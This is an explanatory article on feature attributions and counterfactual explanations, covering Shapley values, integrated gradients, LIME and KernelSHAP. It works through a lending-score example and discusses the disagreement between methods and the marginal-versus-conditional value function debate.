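# Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations: how single features and groups are scored, and where the results disagree

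## Features, predictions and the questions an explanation can answer

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two common ways of explaining the output of a machine learning model that is too complicated to read directly. A feature is one input variable of the model, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in an image or a word in a text. A feature attribution is a number that represents how much a feature, or a group of features, contributed to the model's output. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input for which the model gives a different decision.

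Both kinds of explanation are widely used, above all in lending. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. The most popular were general rankings of features (72%) and SHAP, an attribution method (64%). US credit laws have long required lenders to give "principal reasons", which resemble counterfactuals in that they highlight a few features and leave out the rest (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, 2019). In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an Austrian customer, whom a mobile phone operator had turned down after an automated credit assessment, was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge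 the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*), which would be a counterfactual explanation.

### Model, score and decision

A trained model is a function, usually written f, that takes in the values of the features and returns a number, the score. Training is the step in which an algorithm fits f to past records, here records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. Suppose that a lender's model has three features and that training produced this formula, with income and loan amount in thousands of pounds and the monthly repayment in pounds:

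score = 55 + income − loan amount − (monthly repayment ÷ 20)

An applicant who earns £30,000 and wants £20,000, to be paid back at £400 a month, gets 55 + 30 − 20 − 20 = 45. Few real models can be written on one line like this. In the Bank of England survey, gradient boosting, a technique that adds up many small decision trees, made up 32% of the uses of AI that firms reported, and one cannot see the effect of income just by looking at such a sum.

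The lender turns the score into a decision by applying a threshold, such as approving applicants who score 60 or more and refusing the rest. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, stress that many other considerations can come between a model's score and the decision. A lender may combine an estimated probability of default with costs and interest rates, and then grant credit to a fairly risky applicant because the interest rate is high. Refusing credit is therefore different from predicting a default. The lender also chooses the threshold. If the lender moved it from 60 to 50, an applicant with a score of 55 would go from refused to approved, even though the applicant, the model and the score had not changed.

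### Correlated features

Here are eight applicants, who stand in for the whole population of applicants.

| Applicant | Income (£ thousand) | Loan amount (£ thousand) | Monthly repayment (£) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 400 | 45 | refuse |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 55 | refuse |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 400 | 65 | approve |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 200 | 65 | approve |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 65 | approve |
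| 6 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 65 | approve |
| 7 | 40 | 10 | 200 | 75 | approve |
| 8 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 85 | approve |

Two features are correlated when high values of one tend to come with either high or low values of the other. The correlation coefficient measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. For six of the eight applicants, loan amount and monthly repayment are both above average or both below average, and for the other two, one is above and the other below. Since each of these features always lies the same distance from its average, the coefficient is (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5. Income has a correlation of 0 with both.

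Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, give this same pair, loan amount and monthly repayment, as an example of naturally correlated features. The number of a customer's standing orders and the size of their mobile phone bill, by contrast, may be largely independent. In their view, credit-risk data typically has many weak correlations, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and fewer strong ones.

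The expectation of a quantity is its average over the whole population, which for the score is 65. A conditional expectation is the average over only those cases that match what is known. If we know only that an applicant's loan amount is £20,000, the matching cases are applicants 1 to 4, and the conditional expectation of the score is (45 + 55 + 65 + 65) ÷ 4 = 57.5.

So learning the loan amount lowers the expected score by 7.5 points. Of those, 5 come from the loan amount's own term in the formula, because £20,000 is £5,000 above the average loan. The other 2.5 come from the monthly repayment, which averages £350 among these four applicants and £300 among all eight. An explanation could attribute a drop of either 5 or 7.5 points to the loan amount, and the two figures differ only because the features are correlated.

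### Four questions

Applicant 1 has been refused and asks why. The applicant might, for example, want to know how much each feature contributed to the score, which is 20 points below the average of 65. For a model that only adds up its weighted features, and ignoring the correlation, each feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from its average. Income then contributes −10, loan amount −5 and monthly repayment −5, which sum to −20.

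For more complicated models, different attribution methods often give different answers. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function. It summarises a complicated function f in a few numbers, as an average summarises a dataset, and it is useful only if it is clear which question those numbers answer. In their view, counterfactual explanations meet this condition but attributions do not, because methods that disagree so widely cannot all be measuring the same "importance".

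*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences between many methods to two choices: what replaces the features treated as unknown, and how much of the features' joint effects each feature gets. Once both choices are fixed, an attribution has a definite meaning, though perhaps not the one its reader had in mind.

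Applicant 1 may care more about what change would reverse the decision than about the score. The score has to rise by 15 points, and an income of £45,000 would be enough. Suppose the lender offers only the loan amounts and repayments in the table. Cutting the loan to £10,000 but keeping the repayment at £400 a month gives a score of 55, as does cutting the repayment to £200 a month but keeping the loan at £20,000. Both would be refused. Making both changes gives 65, which would be approved. Loan amount and monthly repayment are here a minimal flipping set, a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them change but not when only some do.

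None of this follows from the contributions −10, −5 and −5. Raising the income to the average of £40,000 cancels the largest of them and still leaves a refusal. Applicant 8's high income adds 10 points to the score, but with an income of £30,000 that applicant would still have 65 and still get the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that, in general, a feature with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision, and that the weights do not show whether changing one, two or even all of the important features would be enough to change it. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2021) similarly say in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that changing an important feature may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a different outcome.

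An auditor or a regulator wants instead to know how much the model relies on a feature across everyone. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish how much the feature makes the predictions vary from how much it improves the model's performance. These can differ. A model fitted to too few records might give a large coefficient to an applicant's star sign, which would then change many scores without making any of them more accurate. In the table, the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean of 65, is 125. Income contributes 50 of that, loan amount 25 and monthly repayment 25. The remaining 25 exists only because loan amount and repayment tend to rise together, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

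Finally, someone may ask what would happen in the world if the feature were different. For example, would applicant 1 be more likely to repay after a pay rise? The lender cannot find out by running the model, because its formula reflects associations in past records, and people with high incomes may repay more reliably for some other reason, such as a steady job. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with recruitment. Whether race affects the chance of an interview is a question about causes in the world, while whether an applicant's prediction would switch to "invited" if the CV mentioned Python is a question about a model. The second is far easier to answer, since anyone with access to the model can change the CV and run it again. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a pay rise, so researchers who study causes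 usually have to estimate average effects over many people.

### Features, people and the world

The contributions above also depend on whether features are scored singly or in groups. As a single feature, income (−10) contributes twice as much as loan amount (−5) or monthly repayment (−5). But the last two both describe the size of the debt, and as a group they contribute −10, the same as income. In other models, a group can also have an interaction, which is a part of the output that several features produce together and no smaller set of them produces. The lender's formula has none, because it only adds and subtracts. Writers on fairness use "group" for groups of people. From here on, "group" by itself means a group of features, and "group of people" is written in full.

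An explanation can also be local, about one prediction, or global, about the model's behaviour over a population. Applicant 2 earns exactly the average income, so income contributes nothing to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score. Yet income is the largest single source of variation in scores across all eight applicants. Both statements are true because the first is local and the second is global.

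The distinction that causes most trouble in practice is between editing the model's input and acting on the world. Changing applicant 1's loan amount to £10,000 in the input, while leaving the monthly repayment at £400, gives a score of 55 and a refusal. But if applicant 1 asks the lender for £10,000 over the same number of years, the repayment also falls, to about £200, and the score is 65. The statement "halving the loan amount alone would not have helped" is true of the edit, but it would have been bad advice for an applicant considering a smaller loan. According to Barocas and colleagues, one easily overlooked assumption behind such explanations is that a change in a feature's value corresponds clearly to something a person can do.

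### Where the two families came from

Counterfactual explanations of models go back to 2014 work by David Martens and Foster Provost on programs that label web pages as adult content. They explained a label by identifying a set of words without which the page would have received a different one. The idea reached a much wider public through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wanted to explain automated decisions under European data protection law without disclosing how the model works. Their leading example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and they note that it requires no knowledge of causes in the world.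 This makes the explanations easy to produce, but it is also why the advice about the smaller loan could go wrong.

There is some dispute over who came first. Wachter and colleagues regarded the 2014 method as specific to documents and hard to extend to quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, reply that this was a misreading and that the framework was always general.

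The best-known attributions come from an older idea in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the gains of a joint enterprise. It gives each member the average of what they add when the members join one at a time, over all possible orders. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as an evaluation, made in advance, of a player's prospects in a game. To apply the rule to a model, one treats the features as the players and the prediction as the gains. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, list three earlier methods that had already done this with the same equations. They added a common framework for six existing methods, a proof that only one attribution of this form has three properties they considered desirable, and the name SHAP.

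They also had to define a model's output when some features are unknown, and they chose the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they offered an approximation that treats the features as independent. When we know only that an applicant's loan amount is £20,000, the approximation gives an expected score of 60 instead of 57.5.

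## Dividing one prediction among single features

Most attribution methods compare the model's output with and without a feature. A credit model cannot run with a blank where the income should be, so these methods first need a value function v(S), which fixes the output for the case where we know only the features in the set S. Lundberg and Lee's conditional expectation is one value function. The simplest uses a baseline, a single reference input that supplies the values of all missing features:

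v(S) = f(x_S, b_−S)

The features in S keep their values from the input x, and the others take theirs from the baseline b. Suppose the lender's baseline is an applicant who is average in every respect, with an income of £40,000, a loan amount of £15,000, a repayment of £300 and so a score of 65. If S contains only the loan amount, which is £20,000 for applicant 1, v is 55 + 40 − 20 − 15 = 60, the same as under Lundberg and Lee's independence approximation. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two approaches always give the same value for linear models. For other models they can differ.

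### Adding, removing and averaging

Interactions between features make a prediction hard to divide, and the lender's formula has none. We can see the difficulty in a smaller model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Known features | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 |

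There are 2 points to divide. If we start from the baseline and add each feature alone, x₁ raises the output by 1 and x₂ doesn't change it, so the attributions are (1, 0), which sum to 1. If we start from the full input and remove each feature alone, the output falls by 2 without x₁ and by 1 without x₂, so the attributions are (2, 1), which sum to 3. Both sums are wrong because the product x₁·x₂ needs both features, so the first method leaves it out and the second counts it once for each feature.

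The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 1 and x₂ then contributes 1. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0 and x₁ then contributes 2. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which sum to 2.

Fumagalli and colleagues use these three calculations to sort many published methods. They call the result of adding a feature alone its pure effect, the result of removing it from the full input its full effect, and the Shapley value its partial effect. The pure effect leaves out all interactions, the full effect includes every interaction the feature takes part in, and the partial effect includes a share of each of those interactions. For the lender's formula, all three calculations give −10, −5 and −5 for applicant 1.

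When features interact, even the sign of a feature's score can depend on how the interactions are counted. Fumagalli and colleagues analyzed a language model's rating of the film review "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. By itself it lowers the rating a little, but together with "bad" it helps to reverse the meaning.

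### The Shapley formula and its axioms

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 for the set with both of the others.

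Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every set of the remaining features. The null player axiom means that a feature that never changes v gets zero. Linearity means that if one model is the average of two others, its attributions are the averages of theirs. Pure and full effects also satisfy the last three axioms, but not efficiency.

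The proof of uniqueness, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also shows what the formula does with interactions. Consider a value function that equals 1 when all members of some set T are known and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change it, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1 ÷ |T|. Every value function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of such simple ones, and linearity then settles all the attributions. If m(T) is the weight of T in that sum, the Shapley value is

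φᵢ = Σ m(T) ÷ |T|

summed over every set T that contains i. When T has several members, m(T) is their interaction. In the small model, m is 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 for the pair. Each feature gets half of the interaction, which again gives 1.5 and 0.5.

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the same point with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets all of its own term, half of x₁·x₂ and a third of x₁·x₂·x₃, for a total of 11/6. The longer formula gives the same result: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 11/6.

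### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of a model with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. Computing it for a neural network takes little time, since one backward pass yields the gradients for all features. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps.

A plain gradient measures sensitivity but does not divide up the prediction. A common variant, "gradient times input", multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. This divides the prediction exactly if the model is a weighted sum with no constant term, but in other models the attributions can sum to much more than the output. For example, f = x₁²·x₂ outputs 1 at (1, 1), but the gradients are 2·x₁·x₂ = 2 and x₁² = 1, so the attributions sum to 3. Attributions can also be too small, because a feature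 that has already changed the output a lot can have a gradient near zero where the function has flattened out.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to avoid both problems. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

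For f = x₁²·x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the point on the line at stage α is (α, α). The gradients there are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. These averages sum to 1, as efficiency requires (papers on integrated gradients call this property completeness).

Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points according to Sarpong and Commey. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark study of methods for tabular data, used 50 steps and took the gradient at the far end of each. On this function, that gives about 0.687 and 0.343, which sum to 1.03. With only one step, the method becomes gradient times input and gives 2 and 1.

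The Shapley value for the same function and baseline is (1/2, 1/2). If either feature is zero, the output is zero, so the whole output is an interaction of the two, which the Shapley value splits equally. The two methods differ because they evaluate the model at different points. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline uses only the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where squaring x₁ makes no difference. Integrated gradients uses the points between the baseline and the input, where the output responds twice as strongly to x₁ as to x₂. The two methods agree on x₁ + x₁·x₂, which contains no squares.

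Both methods satisfy efficiency, linearity and versions of the other two axioms, so those axioms give no reason to prefer either method. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) lists one further property that only the Shapley value has. If a model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising the feature should not lower its attribution. Take f = x₁·x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂), with an output of 0 at the baseline (0, 0). When x₁ rises from 1 to 3 and x₂ stays at 1, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley attribution of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its integrated gradients attribution falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. In credit scoring with integrated gradients, an applicant with more missed payments could have a higher predicted risk but be told that the missed payments contributed less to it.

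### LIME

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program creates many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, gives each a weight π(z) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original, and then looks for the linear formula with the smallest weighted error:

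minimise Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d ]²

The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the explanation, and they depend on how far the copies spread. For f = x₁²·x₂ around (1, 1), suppose the two features vary independently and symmetrically across the weighted copies, each with a standard deviation of σ. With enough copies, the coefficients are 2 for x₁ and 1 + σ² for x₂. When σ is very small, they match the gradients, 2 and 1. They are equal at σ = 1, and x₂ ranks first when σ is larger. The model does not determine a correct σ, so someone has to decide how local the explanation should be.

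### Keeping the cost down

Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. That is 8 sets for the lender's three features, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Pure and full effects require only two evaluations per feature. One way to approximate Shapley values is to draw some of the feature orders at random and average what each feature adds.

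KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. Each data point is now a set of known features, its value is v(S), and a set with s members has the weight

(d − 1) ÷ [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three members have weight 1/4 and sets of two have weight 1/8. The fitted formula must also match v exactly for the empty and the full set. In the model x₁ + x₁·x₂, this forces the two coefficients to sum to 2, while the remaining two data points call for 1 and 0. The best compromise misses each by a half, at 1.5 and 0.5.

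Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all sets gives the Shapley values. In practice the program estimates them from a sample of sets. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest used 12 features, which make 4,096 sets. With 1,500 samples and 40 background cases to fill in missing features, each explanation took roughly 2.5 seconds.

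TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it works only for models made of decision trees. The route through a tree depends only on the features tested along it, so the algorithm can track many sets of features at once as it moves down the branches. Its running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, T·L·D² is 80,000, however many features the data has. TreeSHAP gives exact results for either of two value functions, which differ when features are correlated.

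### The disagreement problem

By the early 2020s, data scientists could run several of these methods on one prediction and get a different ranking of the features from each. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) measured how much the rankings differed. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Their four datasets were COMPAS (seven features of criminal defendants), German Credit, a collection of news texts and the image collection ImageNet. They trained or reused six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.

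They used six measures of agreement. Four compare the k features with the largest attributions: the share that two methods have in common, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that have both the same rank and the same sign. If one method's top two features are income and then loan amount, and another's are loan amount and then income, the first measure is 1 and the second is 0. The other two compare whole rankings, one by rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) and the other by the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

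For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Some pairs agreed well on COMPAS and German Credit, though, such as plain gradients with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. On news texts, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in most comparisons. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

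Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it and gradient times input in 7%. The reasons they gave were a method's theory or publication date (33%), its fit with their intuition (32%), and the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, and one wrote that data scientists resolve them by "picking their favorite algorithm". Five had no clear way of resolving them, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked examples with strong disagreement, so the study is better evidence of how people choose between conflicting explanations than of how often explanations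 conflict.

Later work has mostly been about where the disagreement comes from. The reviewed version of the study, Krishna et al. (2024), already cites one explanation, by Tessa Han and colleagues, that all these methods approximate the model by a linear function near the input, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and argue that it arises mainly because the methods measure effects differently, and much less because some are worse than others. They trained a network on artificial data in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, and x₂ averaged 2. For x₂, plain gradients gave a score of about 1 in every case, gradient times input gave about 2 on average, and integrated gradients with the average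 case as its baseline gave scores centred on zero.

The lender's formula shows the same thing without any network. Here are four explanations of applicant 1's score.

| Method | Income | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 per £1,000 | −1 per £1,000 | −0.05 per £1 |
| LIME, per standard deviation | 7.1 | −5 | −5 |
| Gradient times input | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, average applicant as baseline | −10 | −5 | −5 |

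All four are correct. Income has a positive gradient because more income raises the score, and a negative Shapley value because this applicant earns less than average. Compared with an income of zero, the same £30,000 adds 30 points. The ranking by gradient also depends on the units. If the lender recorded repayments in thousands of pounds, their gradient in the first row would be −50 and would rank first instead of last. Most of these differences would count as disagreement under Krishna and colleagues' measures, even though the model is fully known.

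Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They trace the differences to five choices and propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these choices along with their results.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what a missing feature means | SHAP, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference | what the prediction is compared with | integrated gradients |
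| Path | the route from the reference to the input | integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | what a network's layers pass back to the input | layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

The methods in the last row apply to neural networks. They start from the output and distribute it backward, layer by layer, until all of it is assigned to the input features.

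I find this reply convincing for disagreements between methods, but it does not excuse a method that disagrees with itself.

LIME and KernelSHAP draw new random samples on each run, so their results for the same case vary even when every choice in the table stays the same. On the same 120 cases, Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, even with 5,000 altered copies per explanation. This variation is estimation error, which anyone can measure by rerunning the explanation with a new random seed.

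*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explainers disagree about a model when they train it. This spares users the confusion, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both fail to measure what the user wanted to know. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for one random forest, along with rules taken from its trees, so that experts can look into the contradictions. The three specialists who tried it found that it helped them avoid trusting a prediction too much, though the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the attributions. A conflict between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP in such a display deserves the most attention, because both estimate Shapley values and, given the same value function and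 background data, should differ only by sampling error.

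## Filling in missing features when features are correlated

There are three common ways to fill in missing features, and each gives a different value function:

baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_−S)

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_−S) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a case drawn at random from the data, and E is the average over such cases. The baseline version is the one from the previous section. The marginal version takes the missing values from every case in the data, even cases that don't match the known features, and averages the outputs. The conditional version does the same with only the cases that match. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

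Suppose we know only that applicant 1 wants a loan of £20,000. For the marginal value, the lender combines this loan amount with the income and repayment of each of the eight applicants. The scores are 45, 55, 65, 65, 55, 55, 65 and 75, which average 60. The conditional value, which uses only applicants 1 to 4, was 57.5. Income and repayment always come from the same applicant, so the marginal calculation keeps any correlation between the missing features and loses only the correlation between known and missing features.

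If the features are independent, the known ones carry no information about the missing ones, so the marginal and conditional versions coincide. For linear models, the marginal version matches a baseline of averages even when features are correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that all three versions coincide when the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning it can multiply different features together but can't square any of them. If the model squares a feature, the match can fail because a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 has a square that averages 1, while the square of its average is 0. It can also fail if features are correlated, because two such features with a correlation of 0.8 have a product that averages 0.8, while the product of their averages is 0.

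### A score for a feature that the model ignores

The model f(x₁, x₂) = 2·x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them), and have a correlation of 0.8. The average of x₁ among cases with a given x₂ is then 0.8·x₂. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the conditional value is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

| Known features | Marginal v, at (1, 1) or (1, −1) | Conditional v at (1, 1) | Conditional v at (1, −1) |
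|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With marginal values, x₁ contributes 2 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, so the Shapley values are (2, 0) at both points. With conditional values at (1, 1), x₂ contributes 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.8, while x₁ contributes 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, which averages 1.2. At (1, −1), the same calculation gives −0.8 for x₂ and (2 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 2.8 for x₁.

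x₂ gets a score because it helps to predict x₁, which the model uses. The score is 0.8·x₂ whatever the value of x₁, so it is positive when x₂ is above average and negative when x₂ is below average. At (1, −1), the low x₂ suggests a low x₁ and hence a low output. The actual x₁ is high, so its score has to offset x₂'s negative score as well as account for x₁'s distance from the average. At (0, 1), the model's output is exactly average, yet the conditional scores are −0.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

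The conditional version also produces an interaction in a model that has none. At (1, 1), x₂ alone has a value of 1.6, but the two features together have the same value as x₁ alone, so their interaction is −1.6, which is split equally between them.

Conditional scores even depend on which unused features we include in the explanation. If we add x₃, an exact copy of x₂, the scores at (1, 1) become about 0.93 for x₁ and 0.53 each for x₂ and x₃. The two features the model doesn't use now have a higher combined score than the one it does. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received a conditional score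 and the other features' scores shrank.

### The dispute over the right definition

Lundberg and Lee defined missing features by the conditional expectation, then computed the marginal expectation as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the definition and tried to improve the approximation. They warned that KernelSHAP can give very wrong explanations when features are correlated, even for a linear model. They favor the conditional expectation partly because it is the guess at the model's output with the smallest squared error for someone who knows only the features in S.

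Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) objected to this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that the approximation was already the right definition. Their main example is a more extreme form of the one above. The model is f = x₁, and the two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. The conditional Shapley value of x₂, which the model does not use, is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0.

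Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the null player axiom for Shapley values, because the axiom concerns v, not f. Learning x₂ changes the conditional v, so x₂ is not a null player in that game, although it is irrelevant to the model. But they argue that users care about whether f depends on x₂.

They argue for the marginal value function on causal grounds. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values that someone enters into the model. Normally the two are the same, but anyone with access to the model can set one input by hand without changing the others. The marginal value function is the average output when the inputs in S are set this way and the others vary as they usually do. This argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output. Causal Shapley values need further assumptions about what causes what among the true features.

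Both teams also ran experiments, but each measured errors against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and treated the marginal Shapley value, which is a feature's coefficient times its difference from its average, as the truth. Conditional estimates therefore had larger errors, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. Aas and colleagues treated exact conditional values as the truth. In their test with a linear model and three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP did worse than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These results show how well the software computes each quantity, but not which quantity is right.

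When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ give identical outputs for every real case. At (1, 1), the marginal scores are (1/2, 0) for f and (0, 1/2) for g, while the conditional scores are (1/4, 1/4) for both. If nobody will ever give the models an input where the two features differ, there seems to be little reason for the explanations to differ. But if a person can change x₁ and leave x₂ alone, this will change the output of f but not g, and only the marginal scores show that difference.

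A separate objection to averaging over the data at all is that it can give unequal scores to features the model treats alike. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, in which the model is x₁ + x₂ and the two features are independent, each either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 10%, the scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9 under both the marginal and conditional versions. A single baseline of (1, 1) would give each feature a score of 1. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal scores make sense, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

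### Off-manifold inputs

The marginal version often runs the model on combinations of values that hardly ever occur. Real cases typically occupy a small part of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, and inputs outside it are called off-manifold. Of the eight applicants the lender put together above, two match nobody in the table. One has an income of £30,000 and the other £50,000, and each has a £20,000 loan repaid at £200 a month. This does no harm with the lender's formula, which applies the same linear rule to every input. But a neural network has not been trained on inputs like these, so its output for them may be almost anything.

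Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal values. They also use it to answer the claim that marginal values show how a model depends on its inputs. They argue that a controlled study of that dependence would choose its test inputs carefully, whereas computing marginal values mixes parts of unrelated cases. With images of handwritten digits, this means pasting some pixels of one digit onto another and running the model on the result.

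They tested the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the 10,000 cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the other number. A detection program identified these outliers perfectly, and a good explanation should give the five largest scores to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal procedure did worse because it combined cases of the two kinds, which created new outliers.

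This is better evidence than the experiments above because the right answer does not come from either definition. However, the model is designed solely to detect unusual combinations, so unrealistic inputs are especially damaging for it.

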